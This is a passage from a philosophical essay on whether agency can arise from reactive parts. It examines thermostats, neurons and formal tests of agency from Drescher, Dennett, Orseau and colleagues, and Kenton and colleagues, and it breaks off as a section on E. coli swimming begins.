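# Can agency arise from parts that cannot imagine? Thermostats, neurons and the line between agent and environment

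## The argument and the terms it needs

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is whatever has that capacity. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists all use the word, but they disagree about which things qualify. Everyone counts a person who decides where to cross a street as an agent, and almost nobody counts a stone rolling downhill. Many things fall between these two cases, such as bacteria, immune cells, cruise controls and thermostats, which sense their surroundings and respond in a way that serves some end. Some writers count all of these as agents. In a textbook definition quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), David Poole and Alan Mackworth call anything that acts in an environment an agent, and their examples include worms, thermostats, companies and countries.

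A narrower usage reserves the word "agent" for systems that look ahead. On this view, a thermostat only reacts, switching on a heater when the room gets colder than its setting. It is part of the environment in which agents act, like the walls and the weather. But a brain consists largely of nerve cells, which also only react. So anyone who excludes the thermostat needs to explain how agency arises from nerve cells.

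### The argument and the reply

The argument depends mainly on three terms. A *reactive system* produces output from its present input and stored state, without working out what an action would lead to. It can have a memory. A vending machine, for example, is reactive even though it keeps count of the coins. *Imagination* means representing, inside the system, what would happen if the system took a certain action, before it takes that action. The representation need not be a mental picture. A *planner* imagines the outcomes of several possible actions and chooses between the actions by comparing those outcomes.

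The essay *Feedback is central to agency* illustrates the difference between reacting and planning with two designs for an autonomous car. One car follows a rule to edge left whenever a vehicle comes too close on the right. The other simulates the traffic and searches the simulation for a plan. The essay classes both as "adaptive systems" and treats the simulating kind as one very powerful special case.

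With these terms in hand, the argument against the thermostat goes as follows.

1. An agent selects its actions by what they would bring about.
2. Selecting actions in that way requires imagination, because the outcome does not exist yet and something inside the system has to stand in for it.
3. A thermostat has no imagination.
4. Therefore a thermostat is not an agent.
5. Whatever is not an agent belongs to the environment of the agents around it.
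6. Therefore a planner that models a room should count the thermostat among the room's laws.

To see the last step from the planner's side, suppose a household robot is considering whether to open a window. It predicts that cold air will come in, the temperature will drop below the thermostat's setting, and the heater will start. The robot can treat the thermostat as a fixed regularity, like the tendency of cold air to sink, because the thermostat has no expectations to model. A person on the sofa is harder to treat this way. She may see the robot heading for the window and object before it gets there, and to predict that, the robot has to model what she predicts.

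The reply accepts the first five steps and applies them to the brain.

7. A neuron has no imagination either. It combines the signals that reach it and fires or stays silent, and no step in the cell works out what firing would lead to.
8. Therefore, by the reasoning of steps 1 to 5, a neuron is not an agent and belongs to the environment.
9. A brain is nothing more than neurons, and other cells no more imaginative than they are, in a certain arrangement.
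10. Therefore either brains are environment too, or the arrangement supplies what no single part has.

Hardly anyone will accept that brains are environment, because people who weigh up outcomes are the cases that make premise 1 appealing. The remaining option is that the arrangement of the parts makes the difference. This reply blocks an inference that the argument makes tempting but does not state, from "no part of this imagines" to "the whole does not imagine". It does not make the thermostat an agent, and it leaves steps 1 to 4 intact. A critic can still deny step 9, or insist that no arrangement of such parts could be enough, as several famous thought experiments about mechanical minds suggest.

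In *Pulling Our Own Strings*, an interview with Reason magazine, the philosopher Daniel Dennett defends the reply in its general form. He responds to the complaint that explanations of the mind rely on a homunculus, a little man in the head who does all the clever work and whose own cleverness nobody explains. Dennett accepts homunculi as long as they are stupid. He replaces the clever one with a team of less clever ones, and each of those with a team less clever still, until the regress "bottoms out with the neurons". At higher levels, the assemblies of these parts are quite agent-like. He adds that a brain able to take responsibility differs from one that cannot in its organization, not its physics.

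Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, built a vocabulary on the same idea, but his labels are the reverse of those used above. In the *Glossary and Bibliography* of his book on the mind as a society of simple processes, an "agent" is one of the simple parts, and an "agency" is an assembly of parts viewed in terms of what it accomplishes as a unit. In biology, Watson (2023) argues that the agency of a system can exceed the sum of the agency of its parts, even on a modest notion of agency. None of these accounts identifies which arrangement of parts is sufficient for agency. Dennett's descent from clever to stupid is a plan for an explanation, which someone still has to carry out for an actual mechanism.

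### Choice as a kind of computation

Premise 1 refers to selecting actions by what they would bring about. The computer scientist Gary Drescher has worked out what that could mean for a machine. Dennett credits him with distinguishing *situation-action machines* from *choice machines*. A situation-action machine has a stock of rules of the form "in situation X, do A". Dennett compares it to someone who carries a list in a wallet, consults it for each decision and does what it prescribes without knowing why. A choice machine considers its options, anticipates the likely outcome of each, and picks according to how much it values those outcomes. In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) titles a section on the contrast "Situation-Action versus Prediction-Value Machinery", after the prediction and value that the rule list lacks.

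Drescher's own illustration comes from a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. He imagines a virtual world that runs as a computer program. The program fixes the initial state and the rule for computing everything that follows, so nothing in that world could happen differently. A creature in it stands between some fruit and a cliff. It reasons that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left. It assigns positive value to the fruit and negative value to the fall, so it moves right.

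A situation-action machine maps a situation *s* to an action *a = f(s)*. The creature uses a model *M* to predict the outcome *M(s, a)* of each available action, scores each outcome with a value function *V*, and takes the action for which *V(M(s, a))* is highest. *M* is a *world model*, an internal structure that a system can use to predict how its surroundings respond to actions.

As long as *M* and *V* stay fixed, the creature's action depends only on the situation, so an observer could in principle list all its behaviour in a table of situations and actions. The two kinds of machine can therefore behave identically, even though they work differently inside. But if the fruit turns out to be poisonous, the creature has to revise just one value, and its behaviour changes wherever fruit is at stake. In a situation-action machine, every rule that leads to fruit has to be rewritten.

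Drescher thinks it doesn't follow from a program settling the outcome in advance that the creature made no choice. On his account, choosing is a computation that selects an action according to how desirable things would be if the agent took it. Adding up a column of numbers also has a predetermined result, but the adding still happens. Clark's 2006 review of *Good and Real* quotes a similar example from the book, in which a motor exerts force even though physics fixed in advance that it would. The creature's reasoning about what would happen if it moved left ensures that it never does. A fatalist creature, convinced that nothing it did could matter, would skip this reasoning and fare worse.

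Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, reaches a similar conclusion in *Possibility and Could-ness* by considering a simple planning program. The program has to treat its basic actions as available, or it has nothing to search through. "I could throw the rock" then describes how the program labels its options, and deterministic physics does not change that label.

*Did freedom evolve?* (2010), a post on the blog *Why Evolution Is True*, objects that redefinitions of free will of the kind Dennett favours avoid the ultimate question of whether we could really have done otherwise, and suggests that their purpose may be to rescue moral responsibility. This objection has some force as a complaint about free will, but it does not affect the dispute over the thermostat. That dispute needs only the claim that some machines run through alternatives before acting and others do not,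 which holds in a deterministic world however we define freedom.

Drescher himself points out a more serious gap. The whole argument depends on the relation he calls "would be-if", which links an action to what would be the case if the agent took it. He mentions formal treatments by the philosopher David Lewis and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but doubts that either is necessarily the right one for choosing, and he presents no theory of his own in the talk. Intuition is enough for a fruit and a cliff, but in a tangle of cells or an artificial network it may be far from obvious whether an internal state represents what *would* happen if the system acted or only correlates with what usually happens.

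### Trials in the head

The idea that thinking is a way of trying things out is older than Drescher's machines. Craik (1943) gave it a mechanical form in *The Nature of Explanation*. He divided prediction into three steps: a person translates an external process into symbols, reasons from them to further symbols, and translates the result back into events, for instance by building a bridge to the finished design. The reasoning gives the person roughly what they would learn by building the bridge haphazardly and sending a train over it.

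Craik then observed that things other than minds can do this too. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, an assembly of pulleys on levers, combines oscillations of different frequencies so that their sum tracks the height of the water at a given place. It looks nothing like a tide, but it is a model in Craik's sense because it has a similar "relation-structure", meaning that it works in the same way as the tide in the respects that matter. Shipbuilders tested the design of the liner *Queen Mary* with a model in a tank because a model is cheaper and more convenient than a liner. Craik supposed that nervous systems offer a similar advantage, since a brain only has to produce patterns of excitation and not objects that stay standing. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives, settle on the best, and react to situations before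 they arise.

The tide predictor shows that prediction can arise from parts that cannot predict, since no single pulley in it predicts a tide but the whole assembly does. The machine cannot plan, however, because it has none of what Craik calls the organism's "own possible actions" to consider, and its forecast has no effect unless somebody reads it. Prediction becomes imagination, in the sense defined above, only when the things a system varies include its own actions.

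The philosopher Karl Popper, who came to the subject from the theory of knowledge, held that all organisms, "from the amoeba to Einstein" (as quoted in The New York Review of Books), solve problems by trial and error. They differ in where the trial takes place and what suffers the consequences of an error. Dennett turned this into a ranking of creatures in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Darwinian creatures are born with fixed behaviour. At Drescher's cliff, those that go left die, and after many generations only those that go right remain. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try actions in the world and repeat the ones that are rewarded. They can learn which fruit is sour this way, but at the cliff a wrong first try kills them. Popperian creatures test possible actions on an inner model of the world and reject the worst before moving. Dennett named them after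 Popper, who said that such testing lets our hypotheses die in our stead.

By the definitions above, a Skinnerian creature is still a reactive system. Experience changes its stored state, which changes its responses, but it never works out what an action would lead to. Learning and imagination are therefore separate abilities, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

Where real animals fall in the ranking is a question for experiment, and the writers mentioned so far disagree about it. *Reason*'s review of Dennett's later book, *Freedom Evolves*, groups amoebas, birds and most other animals together as situation-action machines. Craik thought that animals could represent danger before it came, though to a lesser extent than people, and so avoid it without repeated bitter experience.

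### Weak and strong emergence

"The arrangement supplies what no part has" can mean two different things. A property is *weakly emergent* if no part has it but it follows from the parts and their arrangement. For example, a traffic jam on a crowded motorway can drift backwards while every car in it moves forwards, and someone who knew each car's position and each driver's habits could calculate the jam's motion. A property is *strongly emergent* if it would not follow even from complete knowledge of the parts and their arrangement. Examples are few, and all are contested. The usual everyday candidate is an experience such as the smell of coffee as it seems to the person smelling it. Some philosophers hold that a complete description of the molecules, the nose and the brain would still leave that out, and others deny it.

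The reply to the thermostat argument requires only weak emergence, so it does not depend on anything mysterious. But if imagination follows from the way neurons are arranged, it should be possible to identify the connections that produce it and show how they do so. Saying only that imagination "emerges" from neurons does not explain it.

The coffee example also shows why asking whether a system selects its actions by their imagined outcomes (agency) is different from asking whether there is anything it is like to be that system (consciousness). Drescher explains the two separately. According to Clark, he takes consciousness to be what happens when a system represents its own episodes of representing, which the creature by the cliff need not do to choose the fruit.

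### Three questions

The argument and the reply conflate three questions that are better treated separately, because answering one does not commit a person to an answer to the others.

The main question in the reply is whether arranging reactive parts in the right way is enough to produce imagination. Answering it requires a mechanism whose parts are clearly reactive but which clearly imagines as a whole, and an account of how the wiring makes this possible. A single clear case would show that arrangement can be enough in principle, though not that brains work the same way.

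Someone can grant all this and still doubt that imagination is the right criterion for agency. Poole and Mackworth's definition does not require it. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026) reports a similar dispute among biologists. A white blood cell chasing a bacterium seems to be trying to accomplish something. Some biologists think it is only carrying out automated routines refined by natural selection, while others doubt that this is the whole explanation. There is little to argue about if premise 1 simply stipulates how to use the word "agent". But if it is meant to pick out systems that behave in some importantly different way, it can be tested, and a reactive system that did everything a planner does would be strong evidence against it.

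The boundary between agent and environment raises a different difficulty. Steps 5 and 6 move from the claim that the thermostat is not an agent to the advice that a planner should count it among the room's laws. But the same advice can apply to something that is an agent. In a thought experiment from Drescher's talk, a benefactor offers a person two boxes, and the person may take both or only the opaque one. The benefactor has already predicted the choice by recording the local state of the world in great detail and running a simulation faster than real time. To the benefactor, the person is a predictable part of the scene, much as the thermostat is to the robot, yet Drescher holds that the person chooses. If he is right, a modeller can sometimes treat an agent as part of the environment without losing accuracy, and "belongs to the environment" may describe how the modeller has divided up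 the scene more than it describes the thing itself.

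## A single thermostat

The simplest household thermostat uses a bimetallic strip, two thin bands of different metals welded face to face, and has no chip or program. One metal expands more than the other when heated, so the strip bends as the room warms and straightens as the room cools. In a cold room, an electrical contact at the strip's free end touches a second contact and completes the heater's circuit. As the room warms, the strip bends away and breaks the circuit. Turning the dial moves the second contact, which changes how far the strip must bend to break the circuit.

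The strip, heater and room form a *control loop*, a circuit that senses a quantity, compares it with a wanted value and acts to reduce the difference. The wanted value, or *reference value*, is the number on the dial. Inside the device, it exists only as the position of the fixed contact, and nothing represents the current temperature as a number either. The comparison consists of two pieces of metal touching or not touching.

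### The loop at work

Suppose it is 0°C outside and the dial is at 20. The room loses heat in proportion to the difference between inside and outside, at a rate of 0.1 per hour, so at 20 degrees it cools by 2 degrees an hour. The heater adds 3 degrees an hour while it runs. If *T* is the temperature of the room and *u* is 1 when the heater runs and 0 when it does not, then

change in *T* per hour = 3*u* − 0.1 × (*T* − outside temperature).

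A heater that never switched off would warm the room until the loss also reached 3 degrees an hour, at 30 degrees. Holding the room at 20 takes only 2 degrees an hour, so the heater has to run two-thirds of the time. No component calculates this fraction. Real thermostats close the circuit slightly below the setting and open it slightly above. If this one switches on at 19.5 and off at 20.5, the heater runs for about an hour, stays off for half an hour and starts again.

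On a milder day, when it is 10 degrees outside, the same room loses only 1 degree an hour at 20, and the heater runs a third of the time. The room stays at the same temperature, although the thermostat has no outdoor sensor and no rule about the weather. *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how this can confuse an observer who does not know that the thermostat is there. Cold weather seems to affect only the house's gas consumption, not its temperature, and burning more gas does not seem to warm the house. A planner that counts the thermostat among the room's laws, as step 6 of the argument recommends, therefore has to learn how the room behaves with the thermostat in it, because the law of cooling alone would give it wrong predictions.

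Now someone opens a window and triples the rate of loss, to 0.3. Even with the heater running continuously, the room can now be held at only 10 degrees. The temperature drops from 20 to about 12 in five hours and then slowly approaches 10, while the circuit stays closed. No part of the thermostat registers that the temperature is moving the wrong way. *The Road to Wanting* describes a similar case, in which a thermostat's sensor is stuck at 67°F and the heater keeps running even though the reading never rises.

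A stranger fault shows more clearly how the thermostat differs from a planner. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it removes 3 degrees an hour instead of adding them. Once the room falls below the setting, the contacts close and the room gets colder, which bends the strip further and keeps them closed. The temperature passes freezing after about five hours and heads towards −30. Leaving the unit off would be much better, since the room would then settle at 0. But the thermostat still follows the same *policy*, the rule that maps what a system has sensed to what it does. It closes the circuit when the room is too cold and opens it when the room is warm enough.

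By the definitions given earlier, this is a reactive system. It even has a small memory, because between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees the state of the switch depends on which limit the room reached last. But no step works out what closing the circuit would lead to, so premise 3 of the argument, that a thermostat has no imagination, holds for this device. (Some theorists hold that every good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates, a claim that belongs with the lookup tables discussed later.)

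### Beliefs about a cold room

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", credited a thermostat with three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also gave it a goal, that the room should be OK. McCarthy conceded that nobody needs these ascriptions to understand a thermostat, but he chose it because such a simple case shows clearly what ascribing a belief involves.

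The rewired heater shows how little McCarthy ascribed to the thermostat. As the room cools towards −30, the thermostat correctly "believes" that the room is too cold. If it makes a mistake, the mistake is about what the heater does, and McCarthy's list contains no belief about that. The three beliefs on the list are all about the present state of the room, so someone can accept them and still agree that the thermostat has no imagination.

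Dennett defends such ascriptions with the *intentional stance*, which predicts a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent and asking what an agent with its beliefs and desires would do. A falling stone can instead be predicted with the physical stance, which uses physical laws and the thing's constitution. On Dennett's view, whether something "really" has beliefs depends only on how reliably and widely the intentional stance predicts what it does.

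Dennett did not think a plain thermostat had beliefs about heat. In the essay *True Believers* (1981), he pointed out that the same control mechanism, attached to other parts, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most it "believes" that something is too much one way or the other. He then imagined enriching its connections to the world with an eye that can spot shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It could also choose its fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. With each addition, the device becomes harder to use for anything except heating a room, and its internal states are more definitely about temperature. Dennett saw no point in this series at which real representation begins.

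Dennett's gradual series is a good argument against a sharp threshold for belief, but a weaker one against a threshold for imagination. A thermostat that infers the season from a map still might not compare possible actions. One that chooses a dealer by working out what each would charge over the winter does compare them, and someone inspecting the two mechanisms could find the difference. Planning is one of many abilities Dennett adds, so the series does not show that the plain thermostat already has a little of it.

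Poole and Mackworth require less of an agent than either of these accounts does, and their definition includes the thermostat. In *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of their textbook, they write that a thermostat has preferences embedded in it, such as keeping the room pleasant, although it arguably does not know that these are its preferences. Often the preferences are the designer's. They use "purposive" only for agents with preferences or goals, and group all other agents together as "nature". But they treat whether something is purposive as a modelling assumption, which may suit one application and not another. In their example, a customs service that trains a dog to sniff out drugs should model the dog as purposive, while someone else may treat it as part of the environment.

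Leaving a thing's purposes out of a model does not remove them from the thing itself, as with Drescher's benefactor. The household robot can treat the thermostat as a regularity of the room even if the thermostat is an agent in the textbook's broad sense.

### Which description fits better

If agency depends partly on how an observer chooses to describe a thing, it would help to have a way to judge which description is better. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation. It describes a *device* directly, by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by the function it optimizes. An observer watches the system and calculates how probable its behaviour would be under each description.

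On the device side, the observer considers many possible mappings, gives each a prior weight and adds up the weighted probabilities they assign to the observed outputs. Call the total *D*. On the agent side, the observer considers many possible goals. For each goal the observer works out which actions would serve it best in the given environment, and assumes that an agent with that goal nearly always takes one of them. Call this total *A*. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

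probability that the system is an agent = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves through a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle responds only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. That makes 24 possible contexts with four possible moves in each, which allows about 280 trillion fixed rules. Treated as an agent, it has one of only four goals, each a balloon of a different colour. A triangle that follows the walls fits a simple device rule. One that takes an efficient route to the red balloon, turning wherever the route requires, fits a single goal and would need a more arbitrary-looking rule. In their experiments, some paths were classified as those of devices and others as those of agents. A triangle that changed its goal halfway could still count as an agent if such changes were rare.

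They place the thermostat on a "knife edge" between device and agent. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" describes it as a device, and "keep the temperature close to the setting" describes it as an agent. Both descriptions are short and accurate. In the version of the calculation where each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's prior weight, a device description that is one bit shorter than an equally accurate agent description makes "device" only twice as probable. The same weighting guards against calling anything an agent by inventing a goal that assigns value 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else, because writing down such a goal takes about as long as writing down the behaviour.

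The two descriptions are evenly matched only in ordinary rooms, however. In the rewired room, "start heating below the setting" still predicts every movement of the switch, while "keep the temperature close to the setting" wrongly predicts that the circuit will stay open. A defender of the agent description can add that the thermostat has an unshakeable false belief that the unit heats, but this makes the agent description longer, so the device description is better.

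Neither verdict shows whether the thermostat imagines anything. Orseau and colleagues mention the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead. This part is entirely reactive, yet "it wants to win" is a far shorter account of its play than a list of its numerical weights. The calculation measures how useful it is for an observer to describe a system in terms of goals, and such a description can be useful even when the system has no planning step.

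Researchers also disagree about whether agency should depend on an observer at all. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that their probability is subjective, since it depends on the observer's prior weights and computing power. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, because it would then no longer be an objective feature of the system. The rewired heater partly answers this objection, because even if two observers disagree about which description is shorter, they will agree that the switch stayed closed while the room froze.

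### What the thermostat lacks

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant would not count the thermostat as an agent, for a reason close to premise 1. In *Saving Time* (2021), he offers the slogan that agency is time travel, meaning that an agent is a mechanism through which the future can affect the past. An agent models the consequences of its possible actions and chooses on that basis, so "the consequence causes the action", even though the action happens first.

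A reply on an online forum used a thermostat to argue against the slogan. When someone turns up the dial, the heating is caused by the present difference between the room's temperature and the setting, not by the temperature the room will soon reach. Opening a window on a very cold day changes the outcome but not the thermostat's action, so the outcome cannot be causing the action. The reply then extended the point to planners, which act on their present idea of the consequences, built from present knowledge. A planner that doesn't know about the open window will carry out its plan and fail.

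The reply is right about the physics, and Garrabrant does not dispute it. Later in the same essay he says that an abstract model of the consequences comes causally before the choice, which comes before the actual consequences. Without the time travel, the slogan restates the requirement of imagination, so the two sides agree about the planner and can agree about the thermostat as well. Suppose a household robot receives a false report that a window is open. It predicts a cold room and goes to shut the window, though there will be no draught. Changing the prediction changes the robot's action, whether or not the prediction is true. The thermostat contains no prediction that anyone could change in this way.

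*The Road to Wanting* draws the line less strictly, calling behaviour "wantlike" if it steers robustly towards a particular result. A rock that rolls downhill and lodges in the first ravine does not qualify, but it would if it kept changing course to avoid ravines until it reached the bottom. By this standard a thermostat is among the simplest wantlike things, since it brings the house into a narrow range of temperatures from many starting points. But the text adds that a thermostat does not predict probable consequences, search for actions that lead to a preferred one, or learn from how events turn out.

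These three abilities can occur separately. The text describes the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre's experiments on digger wasps. A wasp leaves her prey at the entrance to her burrow while she goes inside to inspect it. Each time Fabre moved the prey a few inches while she was inside, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. She did this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp stopped inspecting after two or three repetitions and took the prey straight in. She seems to have learned something, though the text acknowledges that she may only have been following a more elaborate rule about when to skip a step. Neither wasp's behaviour shows that she pictured the result beforehand.

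Two recent accounts use criteria other than imagination to deny that a thermostat is an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) requires five elements: a standing intent, perception of the situation, an appraisal of its significance, selection within constraints, and feedback that leads to revision. A thermostat keeps its setting and senses the room, but it doesn't appraise what it senses. For Ferreira, an appraisal has to draw on something beyond the current input, such as memory or the expected consequences of an action, and has to weigh how much the situation matters. Comparing the temperature with the setting does neither. The thermostat responds to the same room at 19 degrees in the same way whether the occupants are ill in bed or away for a month. It also receives feedback, but no outcome changes how it behaves next time. Ferreira classes it as a "delegated system",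 one that carries out somebody's instruction without being an agent.

Imagining consequences is only one of several ways to satisfy Ferreira's appraisal requirement, so a system could meet it by consulting a rich memory instead. The framework is also a theoretical proposal for designing personal assistants, with no experimental support, and it offers little to persuade a critic who denies that agency requires weighing significance. The remark about revision is more useful because it identifies something anyone can check.

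Kagan and colleagues base their account on that kind of change and sort systems into three classes. A Class I system has no memory, and an observer could recover its input from its output, apart from noise. A Class II system has internal states and transforms its input irreversibly, but by a fixed rule. In a Class III system, the system's own past activity changes the rule. They hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to that class is not enough. A thermostat "merely reacts", so it does not qualify.

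The paper's treatment of the thermostat is weaker than its conclusion. It puts "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" for control that switches fully on or off. An ordinary thermostat does not fit the paper's Class I anyway, because you cannot tell from a closed switch whether the room is at 5 degrees or 15. The paper's simulated thermostat changes state on a fixed timetable regardless of its input, whereas a real thermostat responds to temperature. These problems do not move the thermostat into Class III, because its rule never changes in either version.

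A more serious difficulty is that changing one's own rules and imagining outcomes are different abilities. Kagan and colleagues' example of a Class III system is an electronic circuit that adjusts its own sensitivity according to slow averages of its past activity, without learning or prediction. Conversely, Drescher's creature between the fruit and the cliff has a fixed model and fixed values, so it applies a fixed rule and would fall into Class II, yet it does what premise 1 requires.

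### A test by changing what actions do

The example of the rewired heater comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which builds a definition of an agent around it. The paper starts from Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. A firm sets the price it expects to bring in the most profit, and would set a different one if it knew that customers responded differently to prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as one chosen for the purpose, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider. The paper therefore defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

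They illustrate it with a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it chose to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. A mouse that chooses right can find the cheese in two ways. It can go right and find the cheese there, or slip left and find it there:

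0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Choosing left succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, so the mouse should choose right. An experimenter can now change the cheese, the ice or both.

| Situation | Ends up where it chose | Cheese on the right | Choosing right succeeds | Choosing left succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese mostly on the left | 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
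| Ice usually reverses the choice | 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| Both changes | 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that has had the chance to learn about either change will switch to the left. If both changes happen together, they cancel out and the mouse keeps choosing right. Small changes can also leave its policy unchanged. If the ice gets worse and the mouse ends up where it chose only 60 per cent of the time, choosing right still succeeds 58 per cent of the time. An experimenter who saw no response could not conclude that the mouse was indifferent to ice, so the test needs changes large enough to make a different policy better.

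To turn this into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues use causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The mouse's choice influences its position, and its position influences whether it gets the cheese. Adding a *mechanism* variable for each of these three variables, which determines how that variable depends on the ones before it, produces a *mechanised causal graph*. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for the position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for the reward is where the cheese is placed.

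The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed and watches whether another mechanism responds. The policy changes when either the ice or the placement of the cheese changes, so an arrow runs from each of them to the policy. If no mechanism responds to another, as in a plain chain of physical causes, the procedure finds no agent.

A further step identifies the mouse's goal. Suppose the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese, and the mouse has time to learn this. It stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that position mattered to it only as a means. The same test cannot show that the cheese is only a means, because the cheese affects nothing else in this graph. But if the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, the mouse also stops responding to where the cheese is placed, since it can no longer influence whether it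 gets any. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that passes both checks *terminal*. A variable is a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow, and a goal if its mechanism sends one out. The procedure thus identifies the choice as a decision and the cheese as its goal, without the experimenter having to assume either.

The mouse's choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. The arrows between mechanisms run the opposite way, from the consequences back to the policy. Kenton and colleagues note that this fits Garrabrant's definition closely. The mouse learns about the ice on earlier trials and adapts on later ones, so nothing in the experiment travels back in time.

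The same test can be applied to the thermostat in place of the mouse. The decision would be closing the circuit, the next variable is the heat the unit delivers, and the goal would be a temperature near 20. Rewiring the heater changes the mechanism behind the middle variable. The thermostat still closes the circuit below 20 as the room cools toward −30, so no arrow runs from the heater to the policy. By this test, the thermostat alone is not an agent.

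The thermostat has no way to learn of the rewiring, so its lack of awareness doesn't excuse its failure to adapt. Awareness is part of the definition. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which bases what it calls functional agency on this definition, states it as adapting *if aware* that one's decisions have different effects. A person can learn of the change from a sentence, a mouse from repeated trials, and Drescher's creature from an edit to its model. The thermostat registers the falling temperature hour after hour, but no part of it could store the information that the heater now cools.

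But passing the test does not require imagination. A mouse could switch from right to left because going right has lately brought less cheese, without representing what would happen if it went left. Dennett's Skinnerian creatures would pass this way. The test separates the thermostat from things that learn what their actions do, but we need further evidence to tell which of those things plan.

The definition has an advantage over the comparison of descriptions. Kenton and colleagues object that the approach of Orseau and colleagues considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake an accidentally optimal thing, such as the rock in the pipe, for an agent. They add that when a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, no description of its behaviour can be much shorter than the behaviour itself. The rock is not the best example, since "stays where it is" is about as short as a device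 description can be and should compete well with any description in terms of a goal. A more convincing example is a caretaker who stands by the heater all winter and works the switch by hand, on at 19.5 and off at 20.5. Her record is identical to the thermostat's and would get the same score. But if somebody rewires the heater, she, unlike the thermostat, will notice the cold and turn it off.

### The thermostat and its designer

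If the designers had known that the unit would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat, perhaps one that closes the circuit when the room is too warm. So if an experimenter changes the heater *before* the design stage, the policy does change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent by itself, but that it is one together with its *creation process*. This is the design, evolution or training that gave a system its policy. They think it is important that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from this process. They conclude the same about most programs trained by reward once the training has stopped, which the report discusses later with learning programs and their boundaries.

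*The Road to Wanting* makes the corresponding point about prediction. The engineer imagined what would happen when the heater came on at 70°F and chose the components accordingly, but the thermostat does not contain that thought. The imagination that premise 2 requires therefore took place in the engineer's mind, some years earlier. The householder can also contribute, by coming home to a freezing room and turning the dial all the way down. The thermostat and householder together then adapt to the rewired heater in an afternoon.

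This helps to explain why intuitions about thermostats conflict. Someone who sees a purpose in the device is right, because it was built the way it was because of how heaters affect rooms. Someone who denies that the purpose belongs to the thermostat is also right, if the question is what would respond if heaters affected rooms differently. But "the thermostat plus its designer" is an odd agent. Most people think of an agent as one physical thing in one place, and this one includes an engineer who may have died before the heater was installed. The designer would have built a different thermostat if heaters had worked differently, but this agent can't do anything about the rewired heater now.

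The verdict also depends on which variables the modeller uses to describe the situation. Kenton and colleagues show this with a thermometer. One modeller includes the designer's blueprint, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings, and finds that the blueprint is a decision aimed at correct readings. Another leaves out the blueprint. In this model the thermometer itself counts as the decision, because the factory would have produced a different one if temperature were measured on a different scale. A third leaves out the correctness of the readings and finds that the blueprint is a decision aimed at producing a certain kind of thermometer. Each model is accurate about the variables it contains. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the choice of variables, and their procedure starts only after somebody has made that choice.

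Critics of the paper have raised a related problem. The procedure needs a division between ordinary variables and mechanisms, but nothing in nature marks which is which. A spinal reflex, for example, could be treated as a policy or as just another link in a chain of causes. Repeated trials partly settle the matter. Whatever varies within a single trial is an ordinary variable, and whatever stays fixed during a trial but may change between trials is a mechanism. The mouse's policy can change after a day on new ice, while the thermostat's would stay the same over any number of winters unless the trials included the design of thermostats. A reflex stays much the same through a person's life, but it would have been different if the species had evolved where pulling a hand away from fire did more harm than good. The test's result therefore depends partly on how long the experimenter waits for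 a response.

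## A bacterium swimming up a chemical gradient

A thermostat is easy to dismiss as a tool because it serves whoever set its dial. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has no designer or user. It is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and has no nerve cells, yet it finds food. Biologists know most of the steps in this process, and none of them involves planning.

### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* swims with about six helical filaments, each with its own rotary motor in the cell wall. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell along a gently curved path, which biologists call a run. When the motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles almost on the spot, then sets off in a new direction.

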